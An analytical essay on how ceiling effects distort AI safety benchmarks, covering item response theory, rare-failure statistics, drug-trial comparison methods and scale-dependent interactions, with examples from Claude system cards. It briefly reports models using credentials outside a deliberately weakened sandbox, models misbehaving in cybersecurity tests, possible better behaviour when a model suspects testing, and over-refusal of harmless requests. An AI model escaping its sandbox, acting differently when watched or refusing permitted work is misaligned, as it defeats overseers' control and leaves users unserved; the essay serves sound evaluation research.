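*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that an adaptive test selects items because they are informative, so they need not be representative of the full test. A strong model may pass only about half of the items it receives, and this pass rate is not evidence of headroom. The evaluator should therefore compare estimated abilities and ignore the raw percentages.

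### What happens at the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates still separate the safest models when their ordinary scores crowd together. In their example, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to abilities nearly five units apart. On 1,000 items, these scores mean 43 failures against 1, a gap more than six times its standard error, so the difference is real. But it is already present in the ordinary scores, and converting them to log-odds (3.1 and 6.9) makes it easier to see without an item response model. Ability and safety score rank the models almost identically, so much of the apparent gain in resolution probably comes from the change of scale.

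The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with high discrimination, so two AI models with ten failures each can get different ability estimates if they failed different items. This weighting helps less as failures become rarer. Scores of 0.999 and 1.000 differ by one item, and no weighting can make one item strong evidence.

A perfect score gives no finite ability, just as it gives no finite log-odds, because a higher ability always fits the results better. Both studies get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about ability made before looking at the answers. They assume a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which pulls every estimate towards 0. The effect is easy to calculate for a simplified test of 1,000 items that all have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1:

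| Failures | Score | Ability with no prior | Prior with standard deviation 2 | Prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.99 | 5.09 |
| 0 | 1.000 | infinite | 6.43 | 5.25 |

The prior hardly matters for the model with 43 failures. For the model with one failure, it changes the estimate by almost two units, and for the perfect model it determines whether a finite estimate exists. With the studies' prior, the top two models are 0.16 apart and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, so they are tied, as they were on the ordinary score.

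The prior also fit the models on Anthropic Red Team poorly. Under it, about 12% of models would have an ability above 1.19, but at least 87% did. The highest estimates on that benchmark therefore depend heavily on a poorly fitting prior.

Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, treats a prior as roughly equivalent to an imaginary test that the person has already taken. By Wright's formula, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 corresponds to four imaginary items of average difficulty, with two right and two wrong. When a model with a perfect score gets a finite ability estimate, all the failures in the calculation come from this imaginary test.

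Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a public database of test results, reports that one of 81 models got the same result on every item in the HELM version of HarmBench. The database's entry for a test of toxic text, Stanford AIMS's *BOLD*, reports the same for 10 of 42 models. The database places no limit on these models' abilities and plots them at the edge of the chart, rather than giving them misleadingly precise numbers.

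A one-item difference between models may disappear when the test is run again. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models a second time, the results on Do-Not-Answer changed on a median of 2.8% of items. A model near the ceiling would probably change less, but a difference of 0.1% is still small enough that a repeat run could alter it.

A lead at the top of an easy test also may not carry over to a harder one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collects HELM Safety results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.00 on Anthropic Red Team and GPT-5 scored 0.99. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.65. Converting the Anthropic Red Team scores to an ability scale would have made Gemini's lead look larger without revealing its weakness on HarmBench.

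Item response theory can delay saturation when a benchmark still contains hard items that the average score obscures. Hofmann and colleagues showed this on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by following one model through the last 30% of its training with 500 items at each stage. Accuracy on random items leveled off, while the ability estimate from adaptively chosen items kept rising. The pool was large enough to supply harder items as the model improved.

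Once a model passes the hardest items in the pool, the method has no harder items to select. Hofmann and colleagues note that the calibration assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model has solved, so researchers can't use it to choose which of these would best test a stronger model until they update it with results from better models. Even then, the method can select only from existing items. Wright's first answer to a perfect score was to "give harder items", with the prior as a fallback when that is inconvenient.

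## Comparing a new model with a reference model already at the ceiling

A developer preparing to release a model usually has a predecessor that people have used for months, and a set of safety tests on which both models score close to 100%. It is tempting to read the tie as evidence that the new model is safe. Written out, the argument is short:

1. The reference model was acceptable.
2. The new model scores the same as the reference model on the safety tests.
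3. Therefore the new model is acceptable.

Published safety reports often contain similar comparisons. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic said in summary that the model performed similarly to earlier ones on harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias. The company added that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, so its comparison didn't rest on the scores alone.

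### Objections to each step

The first premise can later turn out to be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the model's alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, partly because Claude Fable 5 already had that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, rated the risk as "low" instead. The company had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Any mistake in the original judgment carries over to later comparisons, even if the evaluator makes them carefully.

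The second premise is about an average, and two models can reach the same average by failing on different kinds of requests. One model might give out drug recipes and another might help with harassment, while both score 99%. Users of the second model would then face a risk that nobody accepted when approving the first.

A new model that fails as rarely as the reference model, or even less often, can still pose a higher risk if its failures do more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as the company's best-aligned model to date on essentially all available measures. Yet Anthropic rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier models because its rare failures could do more harm.

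Finally, the argument depends on the test being able to show a difference if there had been one. People rarely state this premise, and it is often false at the ceiling.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug researchers have the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one instead of a placebo, often because leaving patients untreated would be unethical. If patients do equally well on both drugs, the drugs may be equally effective, or neither may have had any effect in that trial, for example because the patients would have recovered anyway.

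The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common standards for drug regulators, discusses this in its guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000). A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability, but if a trial finds none, the researchers need other evidence of it. They can cite earlier trials of similar design that reliably separated the established drug from a placebo and show that they ran the new trial to the same standard, or they can add a placebo group as a third arm. This matters for antidepressants, for example, because drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo in an individual trial.

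For a safety test, the third arm would be a model known to behave worse. Anthropic included several such models when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems, and most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5. We could learn little from these two scores alone, because both are so close to the floor. But the rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, so the test can clearly detect a model that behaves much worse.

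This evidence has two weaknesses. First, detecting a model that fails 39% of the time doesn't show that the test can detect one that fails 4% of the time. A better third arm would be a model only slightly worse than the acceptable standard, such as a copy of the reference model trained to misbehave a little more often. Second, a test may lose its sensitivity when the models change. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models did that it suspected it was being tested. If it also behaves better when it is suspicious, a test that detected misbehavior in its predecessors might miss it in Mythos 5.2. Drug researchers call the corresponding assumption constancy, meaning that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones.

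### What a test can record when the reference scores 100%

If the reference model scores 100%, the test can show a decline but not an improvement. Chance alone can also make the new model look less safe. Suppose a test has 500 harmful requests and both models have a true failure rate of 0.2% on such requests. The reference model has a 37% chance of a perfect score. If it gets one and the developer adopts 100% as the baseline, the new model has a 63% chance of scoring lower, even though it is just as safe.

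Comparing a new model with a reference model at the ceiling is arguably fine for a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's tests of single harmful and harmless requests as nearly saturated, but still useful for finding "clear regressions" that the company can correct during training. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests, traced the problem to prompts that contained images, and reduced it.

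A regression test can detect a large decline from a reference model at the ceiling, but it can miss a small one. If the reference model passes all 500 items, the new model must fail at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). A new model with a true failure rate of 2% would fail at least six items 93% of the time, but one with a true failure rate of 1% would do so only 38% of the time, so the test would usually miss the smaller decline. Developers can partly compensate by reading every failed answer instead of waiting for significance. Even so, a pass supports only the claim that the new model is not much worse than the reference.

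In a non-inferiority trial of a drug, researchers decide in advance the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate. They then check whether the data rule out a larger loss. A safety evaluator could do the same and report a numerical margin that others can dispute, instead of saying that the new model "performs similarly."

### The statistics of rare failures

If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

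(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). For 500 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the failure rate. If users sent a million similar requests, a model at that limit would give about 6,000 harmful answers. An evaluator would need 30,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to 0.01%.

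Two perfect scores provide very little information about how the models compare. Suppose the reference model fails once in 10,000 requests and its successor once in 1,000. There is a 58% chance that both get a perfect score on a 500-item evaluation, even though the successor fails ten times as often.

When neither score is perfect, the number of trials needed to detect a change from failure rate *p*₁ to *p*₂ is approximately:

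*n* per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The table applies the formula to models that halve the failures of their predecessors:

| Failure rate, reference to new model | Trials per model | Failures expected from the reference |
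|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 27 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 43 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 |

Each row describes a halving of the failure rate, but detecting it takes over 800 times as many trials in the last row as in the first. When failures are rare, an evaluator needs to see about 47 of them from the reference model to detect a halving (final column), and the lower the failure rate, the more trials that takes.

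These figures are optimistic because they assume independent trials and perfect marking. If an evaluator runs 50 prompts ten times each, and the model tends to give the same kind of answer each time it sees a prompt, the test has closer to 50 independent trials than 500. In the worst case, the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score is about 6% instead of 0.6%. Marking errors also increase the number of trials needed. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, a real fall in failures from 1% to 0.5% looks like a fall from 1.5% to 1%, and detecting it takes about 7,800 trials per model instead of 4,700.

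### Successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes enough detail to show how these problems develop over several releases. Its standard test of harmful requests consists of prompts in seven languages seeking help with things its usage policy prohibits, and the score is the percentage of harmless responses. By the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the score was so high that the company was experimenting with a harder version.

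The original test used about 6,000 handwritten prompts, for harmful and harmless requests together. For the harder one, Anthropic generated 70,000 harmful requests in English and reworded them to make the harmful intent less explicit. It also generated 70,000 harmless requests and gave them elaborate justifications or an academic framing. The results for harmful requests were:

| Model | Original test, all languages | Original test, English only | Harder test, English only |
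|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.48% | 99.28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 99.00% | 98.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.60% | 98.40% |

In English, the harder test was barely more difficult than the original. Opus 4.6 even scored slightly higher on it, and the gap between the best and worst models was 0.88 percentage points on both tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the original test also included requests about explosives, but there is no sign that the rewording created useful headroom.

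On the harder test, Opus 4.6 did score worse than its predecessor by a statistically significant margin. Anthropic attributes this largely to the number of samples, and found no meaningful difference in safety when it read the answers. By the formula above, telling failure rates of 0.82% and 0.72% apart takes about 120,000 trials per model. Anthropic ran its 70,000 prompts both with and without extended reasoning, so the difference was detectable more because the test was large than because it was hard.

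On the original test, the two models were 0.05 points apart, which is within the margin of error. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the data rule out a decline of more than about 0.11 points. A decline of that size would be small in absolute terms, but it would mean a third more failures than Opus 4.5 had.

The results for harmless requests were very different. On the original test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.09% of them, the lowest share of the four models, while Opus 4.6 refused 0.68%. On the harder test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. Anthropic explains that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a long justification as a sign of deception, whereas Opus 4.6 focuses on what the user is asking for. The original test did not reveal this weakness, and its ranking near the ceiling was a poor guide to behavior on slightly different prompts. But the harder test could separate only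 the older models. Opus 4.6 was already within 0.04 percentage points of a perfect score when Anthropic first reported the test, so its successors had almost no room to improve.

#### A new category finds what rewording missed

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reused the harder prompts, but with 1,000 per category instead of 5,000. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 99.14% of the harmful prompts, Opus 4.6 to 99.19% and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.27%. All three were within the margin of error, which had grown from ±0.04 to about ±0.11 points because of the smaller sample. The difference Anthropic detected between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in February would have been too small to detect with this sample.

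The original test, supposedly the easier one, did separate the models, with Mythos Preview scoring 97.84% and Opus 4.6 scoring 99.27%. Almost all of the difference came from a category Anthropic had just added on illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The harder test didn't include this category, so someone who relied on that test would have concluded that the models were equally safe. In this case, covering a new subject did much more to distinguish the models than disguising familiar requests.

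The change also lowered the reference model's score. Opus 4.6 scored 99.64% in its own system card but 99.27% in the card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that scores for earlier models vary between cards because it updates its tests, so readers should compare models only within one card.

#### Scores that fall from the ceiling

Later in 2026 the scores moved away from the ceiling, because newer models did worse. Anthropic now reports the test twice, once for the model on its own through the API, the interface for software developers, and once on the claude.ai website, where the model also receives safety instructions:

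| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% (July card), 99.54% (September card) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

This is good evidence for the regression-test reply. A test that Anthropic had described as nearly saturated in February showed a clear decline by September, after the company had added new categories. But a developer still has to decide how to respond to a decline. Anthropic called Opus 5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 overall, although through the API it failed 44% more often on this test. Fable 5.1 then failed 46% more often than Opus 5. Each step may be tolerable, but together they more than double the failure rate. Drug-trial statisticians call this biocreep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last,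 a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed earlier one.

It is harder to say whether the models have become less safe. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. Typically, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details intended to reduce harm. Anthropic says it deliberately marks such answers strictly, to see more kinds of failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noticed that some of these measures slipped further in the November system card, but suspects the model is often right and the marking rubric wrong. The scores fit either a less safe model or a faulty rubric, and people can only tell which by reading the flagged answers.

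Fable 5.1 scored 2.27 points below Fable 5 through the API, but the two models were only 0.01 points apart with the website's instructions. The instructions may have corrected the weakness, as Anthropic believes, or they may have brought both models so close to the ceiling that the remaining difference no longer shows. Fable 5's website score also rose by about a point between July and September, while its API score didn't change. That rise is roughly as large as the decline from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

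Longer conversations leave more room below the ceiling. On single requests about child sexual exploitation, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored 100% through the API. In conversations where a simulated user gradually steered the model towards harm, they behaved appropriately throughout in 86% to 89% of cases. With margins of error of three to five points, this test could not rank the models either, so it looks stagnant rather than saturated by the definitions of Akhtar and colleagues. But it shows that the perfect scores on single requests were not evidence of perfect behavior.

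### Win rates against a fixed reference

Evaluators can avoid an absolute scale by comparing answers directly. They give the same prompt to a new model and a reference model, ask a judge which answer is better, and report how often the new model wins. This win rate also has a ceiling. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyze such comparisons, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in ability between the two models. Item response theory uses the same curve, with a test item in place of the reference model. On this curve, a model three units better than the reference wins 95% of the time, and one five units better wins 99.3%. Two new models far ahead of the reference will therefore have nearly the same win rate, even if one is much better than the other.

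AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test released by Stanford University researchers in 2023, first compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Win rates were soon near the maximum, at about 95% for GPT-4 and 93% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The second version used the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model, and the win rates fell to about 24% for GPT-4 and 14% for Llama 2 70B.

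Neither model had become worse. The gap between them grew from under 3 percentage points to almost 10, mainly because the new reference moved both scores away from the ceiling. In log-odds, the two models fell by similar amounts, 4.2 and 4.4, as expected under the Bradley–Terry model when only the reference changes. But the researchers also changed the judge, so the remaining difference can't be attributed to a single cause. The old and new percentages are not comparable, so comparing a 2023 model with a later one requires rerunning the 2023 model against the new reference.

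Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts from the team behind the Chatbot Arena website, has a similar history. The first version, in 2024, used an early release of GPT-4 as the reference, and before the end of that year OpenAI's o1 models had win rates above 90%. The second version, in 2025, used new prompts and stronger reference models, with o3-mini for most prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Because the prompts and the reference changed together, a model's lower score on the second version could come from either change.

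For a safety comparison, the obvious reference is the model's immediate predecessor. Unless the two models differ a lot, the win rate stays near 50%, well below the ceiling, but it can be hard to interpret. If both models refuse a harmful request properly, the judge still has to choose, and may do so based on length or politeness. AlpacaEval's developers found that their judge favored longer answers and added a statistical correction for length in 2024. A 60% win rate on harmful requests could mean that the new model is safer, or only that it writes longer refusals.

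## Comparing gains across models of different sizes

Researchers who try an intervention on several models often report that it helps the large ones less. If that is true of safety training, a method that works on a small research model may help less on a larger commercial one. But large models usually start closer to the maximum score, so their gains could look smaller even if the training worked equally well on every model.

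### One result on three scales

Suppose a small model refuses 60% of harmful requests before safety training and 80% afterwards, while a large model goes from 95% to 98%.

| Measure of the gain | Small model (60% to 80%) | Large model (95% to 98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 3 |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Share of failures removed | 50% | 60% |

The small model gains almost seven times as much as the large model in percentage points, but the two gains are nearly equal in log-odds, and the large model gains more by the share of failures removed. "Relative improvement" is ambiguous because it can mean either the proportional rise in refusals, which is a third for the small model and only 3% for the large one, or the proportional drop in failures, which is greater for the large model.

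The large model's gain is also much less certain. On a test of 200 requests, the large model's failures would fall from 10 to 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% fewer failures to 25% more, so the test would not be enough to conclude that the training had any effect. The small model's failures would fall from 80 to 40, with an interval of 31% to 64% fewer.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

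If training helps large models less than small ones, then training and size interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus showed in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) that changing the measurement scale can create or remove many such interactions.

Loftus imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops more in one of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because recall is only an indirect measure of the quality of the stored information, which is what the researcher wants to know about. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating quality to the chance of recall. Under two of them, quality also dropped more in that condition. Under another it dropped equally in both, and under the last it dropped more in the other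 condition. A refusal rate is a similarly indirect measure of how strongly training has changed a model's tendency to refuse.

The problem can also occur without a ceiling. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver with 100 km to travel. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60 km/h. Similarly, equal gains in percentage points can be unequal in log-odds. If the small model had gone from 60% to 63% and the large one from 95% to 98%, both would have gained three points, but the log-odds would have risen by 0.13 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one.

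#### Crossovers

Crossover interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. One kind occurs when an intervention helps one model and hurts the other. If training raises the small model's score from 60% to 80% and lowers the large model's from 95% to 93%, the large model's score still falls under any such rescaling.

The small model can also overtake the large one. Suppose the small model rises from 60% to 97% and the large one from 95% to 96%. The small model gained more on every scale, because its rise includes the large model's entire rise.

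This reasoning fails when scores reach the ceiling. If both models finish at 100%, the small model again appears to have covered the large model's range, but the test can't show where either model really finished. Loftus explicitly assumed that no score was exactly 0 or 1.

If researchers assume that equal underlying improvements add fewer points as scores approach the maximum, they can conclude that a high-scoring model that gains more points than a low-scoring one has improved more. They still cannot tell which model improved more when the high-scoring model gains fewer points, which is the usual finding. Evidence that training helps large models more is therefore harder to dismiss as a ceiling effect than evidence that it helps them less.

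#### A test with three sizes

With at least three model sizes and three amounts of training, some interactions can be shown to be real even without a crossover. The scores below are Loftus's hypothetical numbers, with model labels added:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Short training | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Long training | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The interaction between model size and training is real, because no scale exists on which training adds the same amount at every size. On such a scale, lengthening the training would have to add more than moving from medium to large, because the medium model with long training beats the large model with short training (70% to 65%). Short training would also have to add more than moving from small to medium, because the small model with short training beats the untrained medium model (45% to 35%). The small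 model with long training would then have to beat the untrained large model, but it scores lower (50% to 55%).

Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation. It depends on which score is higher in each of a few pairs, so an evaluator would first have to show that the scores in each pair differ by more than the noise.

### Which scale suits which safety question

Percentage points suit questions about the total amount of harm. If each model receives a million harmful requests, training prevents 200,000 harmful answers from the small model and 30,000 from the large one. A developer deciding which model to train should also consider how much each is used. If the large model receives ten times as many harmful requests as the small one, training it prevents 300,000 harmful answers and becomes the better choice.

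The share of failures removed is more useful when studying persistent attackers. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 2.5 attempts to get a harmful answer from the untrained small model and 5 from the trained one. For the large model, the average rises from 20 to 50. The same measure suits a filter that stops half of the harmful output it receives, because it halves any model's failures.

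Log-odds are suited to testing whether training has the same underlying strength at different model sizes. The comparison also comes out the same whether one counts refusals or failures. But using log-odds means assuming that training shifts every model along the curve used in item response theory, which may not be true. For example, the large model's remaining failures may involve cleverly disguised requests that the training data never covered.

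None of these scales can show an improvement on items that the test doesn't contain. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats performance as a curve over item difficulty and asks when a benchmark can detect a change in one part of that curve. Its main result is that the widest gap in difficulty between a benchmark's items limits which changes the benchmark can detect. If a large model improved only on requests harder than any in the test, its score would hardly change.

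Researchers can let readers choose a scale by publishing the number of passes and failures for each model before and after the intervention. If the large model gains less on all three scales, the claim that training helps it less is better supported, though only a crossover would make that claim independent of scale.

### Tobit models for censored scores

Statisticians call a score censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. The economist James Tobin developed a method for such data, now called the Tobit model. It assumes that respondents' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that the test records the ceiling *b* for any true score of *b* or higher.

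An ordinary analysis treats every recorded *b* as an exact value. A Tobit model instead uses a different formula for scores at the ceiling when it calculates how probable the data are:

- For a score *y* below the ceiling: φ((*y* − *μ*)/*σ*) / *σ*
- For a score at the ceiling: 1 − Φ((*b* − *μ*)/*σ*)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The second formula is the chance that the true score lies at or above the ceiling. Software finds the values of *μ* and *σ* that make the full set of scores most probable.

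Suppose the ceiling is 100, true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 30% of respondents reach the ceiling. The true mean is then 94.8, but the mean recorded score is 92.9. If an intervention raises every true score by 5 points, the recorded mean rises by only 3.0 points.

#### What the simulations found

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data*, used simulated data with known true effects to measure how much ceilings distort ordinary statistical tests. They generated 1,000 data sets for each condition. In one set of simulations, 100 people took a test before and after an intervention with a medium-sized effect. When 10% of the starting scores were at the ceiling, the ordinary estimate of the gain was about 15% too small. With 30% at the ceiling, it was 39% too small.

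The errors were worse when scores were more spread out after the intervention than before it. With a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, the estimate was 44% too small even when 10% of starting scores were at the ceiling. When the intervention had no effect, ordinary tests also showed a significant change in 18% of data sets, instead of the intended 5%.

Wang and Li's simulations of interactions are the most relevant to comparisons between model sizes. Wang and Li set the true interaction to zero and put 10% of the scores on the first test at the ceiling. With 100 people and a moderate correlation between the two predictors, ordinary regression still produced a significant interaction 69.8% of the time. With 500 people, it did so every time. The false interaction was negative on average, so the effect of one factor seemed to weaken as the other increased, which is the same pattern as when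 training seems to help large models less.

When 10% of scores were at the ceiling on the first test, about a quarter were on the second, because both tests had the same maximum and the later scores were more spread out. The Tobit models kept false positives between 5% and 6% with 100 people, but the simulated scores met the models' main assumptions exactly, and real data may not.

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, simulated several other kinds of bounded data. Ceilings hid real interactions and main effects, and some biased results became more certain as the ceiling effect grew. Converting scores to log-odds worked well for one type of distribution, but others needed a different transformation. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a mismatch between the outcome scale and the statistical model tends to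 produce spurious interactions.

#### Whether Tobit models suit safety tests

A Tobit model makes sense only if true values can exceed the maximum score, as they could with a rubric whose top grade covers both good and excellent answers. It makes less sense for a refusal rate, because no AI model can refuse more than 100% of requests. Logistic regression is usually a better choice for pass-or-fail items, since it models the log-odds of passing.

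Šimkovic and Träuble also discuss a theoretical objection to the Tobit scale. On this scale, improvements add up as usual until they suddenly hit a maximum, and the measurement theorists whose work the paper builds on knew of no real quantity that behaves this way. On a log-odds scale, improvements bring the score ever closer to 100% without reaching it.

### Three studies across model sizes

#### Debt collection: almost no room for the larger model

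Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters (9B) on 2,506 simulated conversations to make debt-collection calls in Thai. The law and each creditor's procedure determine what the caller must say and do, such as confirming the debtor's identity before mentioning the debt. Of 43 test scenarios from procedures it had not seen, the model passed 15 before training and 40 afterwards.

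An untrained 27B model passed 37 of the 43 scenarios, so training could have gained it at most 6 more, compared with the 25 that the 9B model gained. Measured by the number of scenarios gained, the benefit would have been smaller for the larger model however well the training worked. The researchers didn't train the 27B model, and they say that their experiment doesn't establish how the effect of training varies with size.

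The same problem affects their comparison of different skills in the 9B model. Training raised its scores on checks determined by the procedure from 67–71% to 93–100%. On checks determined by the conversation, such as whether the model had correctly used what the caller said, it already scored 97–100% before training. The researchers rightly conclude that these checks left little room for improvement, not that training had no effect. Log-odds don't solve this problem, because several of the scores are exactly 100%, where log-odds are infinite.

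#### Small agents: a trend that holds on several scales

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters were more likely to repeat a failed call to a software tool when they saw a record of the failed call and the error message. AI agents normally see this record, and it should discourage them from repeating the call.

Gumaan measured this in several ways. The repeat probability is the chance of choosing the failed call from four candidates. The rise per token is the increase in the log-probability of writing the failed call, divided by its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. An exact repeat occurs if the failed call is the model's top choice at every token. The log-odds column below comes from the average probabilities:

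| Model | Repeat probability | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds | Rise per token | Exact repeats afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14.2% to 87.5% | 73 | 3.7 | 1.21 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.7% to 75.3% | 64 | 3.1 | 0.93 | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5.0% to 47.6% | 43 | 2.8 | 0.71 | 27% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% to 29.6% | 29 | 4.2 | 1.47 | 0% |

Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect weakens with size on every measure. A ceiling can't explain this, because the smallest model finished closest to the maximum and still rose the most. This pattern is better evidence of a real size effect than a trend in percentage points alone, but it comes from only one family, because the other three models in the study each belong to a different family.

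Qwen3-0.6B's rank depends on the measure. Its rise was the largest per token and in log-odds, but the smallest of these four in percentage points, and it never repeated a failed call exactly. Its starting value of 0.6% was so close to the floor that even a large relative increase did not make the failed call its most likely output. That starting value is uncertain, so the model's lead in log-odds may not be real.

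A straight line fitted to all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, would reach zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure to argue against using it, because the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out.

#### Causal reasoning: smaller effects, similar reversal rates

The effects in Xun's *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) were also smaller in larger models, for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. Xun trained small models to predict the result of an intervention in artificial worlds where correlation and causation have opposite signs. Some models received only the results of earlier interventions, while others also received misleading observational data. Xun called a prediction reversed if the model clearly got the direction of the effect wrong.

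With 25 million parameters, the model given mixed evidence reversed the effect in 19 of 50 worlds, compared with 4 of 50 for the model given only interventions. With 0.93 billion parameters, the counts were 14 of 44 and 3 of 50. The gap was similar at both sizes, whether measured in percentage points (30 and 26) or log-odds (about 2.0 for both). From the smaller models to the larger ones, the average size of the predicted effects, as a fraction of the true effect, shrank by a factor of 2.3 with mixed evidence and 4.4 with interventions only.

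Xun concludes that only scale-free measures such as reversal rates are meaningful across these sizes. Reversal rates still depend partly on scale, because Xun counted a prediction as reversed only if its slope was below −0.05. As slopes shrank, more of them fell between −0.05 and 0.05 and were counted as "flat". For the interventions-only model, the number of flat worlds rose from 5 to 33 out of 50. The contrast remained even though this threshold made reversals harder to record. But it may not be the same phenomenon at both sizes, because the larger model's reversals were mostly in different worlds. Xun could not determine whether the slopes shrank because of the training budget or the training settings.

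### Performance gap recovered

Researchers sometimes avoid raw gains by asking how much of the distance to a stronger model an intervention covers. This measure, performance gap recovered, uses the scores of a weak model (*W*), a strong model (*S*) and the weak model after the intervention (*F*):

performance gap recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

A result of 0 means the intervention closed none of the gap, and 1 means it closed all of it. The measure becomes unstable as the weak model's score approaches the strong model's, although it seems to make results comparable across models and across tasks of different difficulty.

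Suppose the weak model scores 90%, the strong one 92%, and the improved one 91%. The improved model has closed 0.5 of the gap between the other two. If its score is one point too high or too low, the correct fraction is 0 or 1. Errors of this size are common, since a score of 91% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the weak model had instead scored 60% and the improved one 76%, the fraction would also be 0.5, but a one-point error in the improved model's score would change it by only 0.03.

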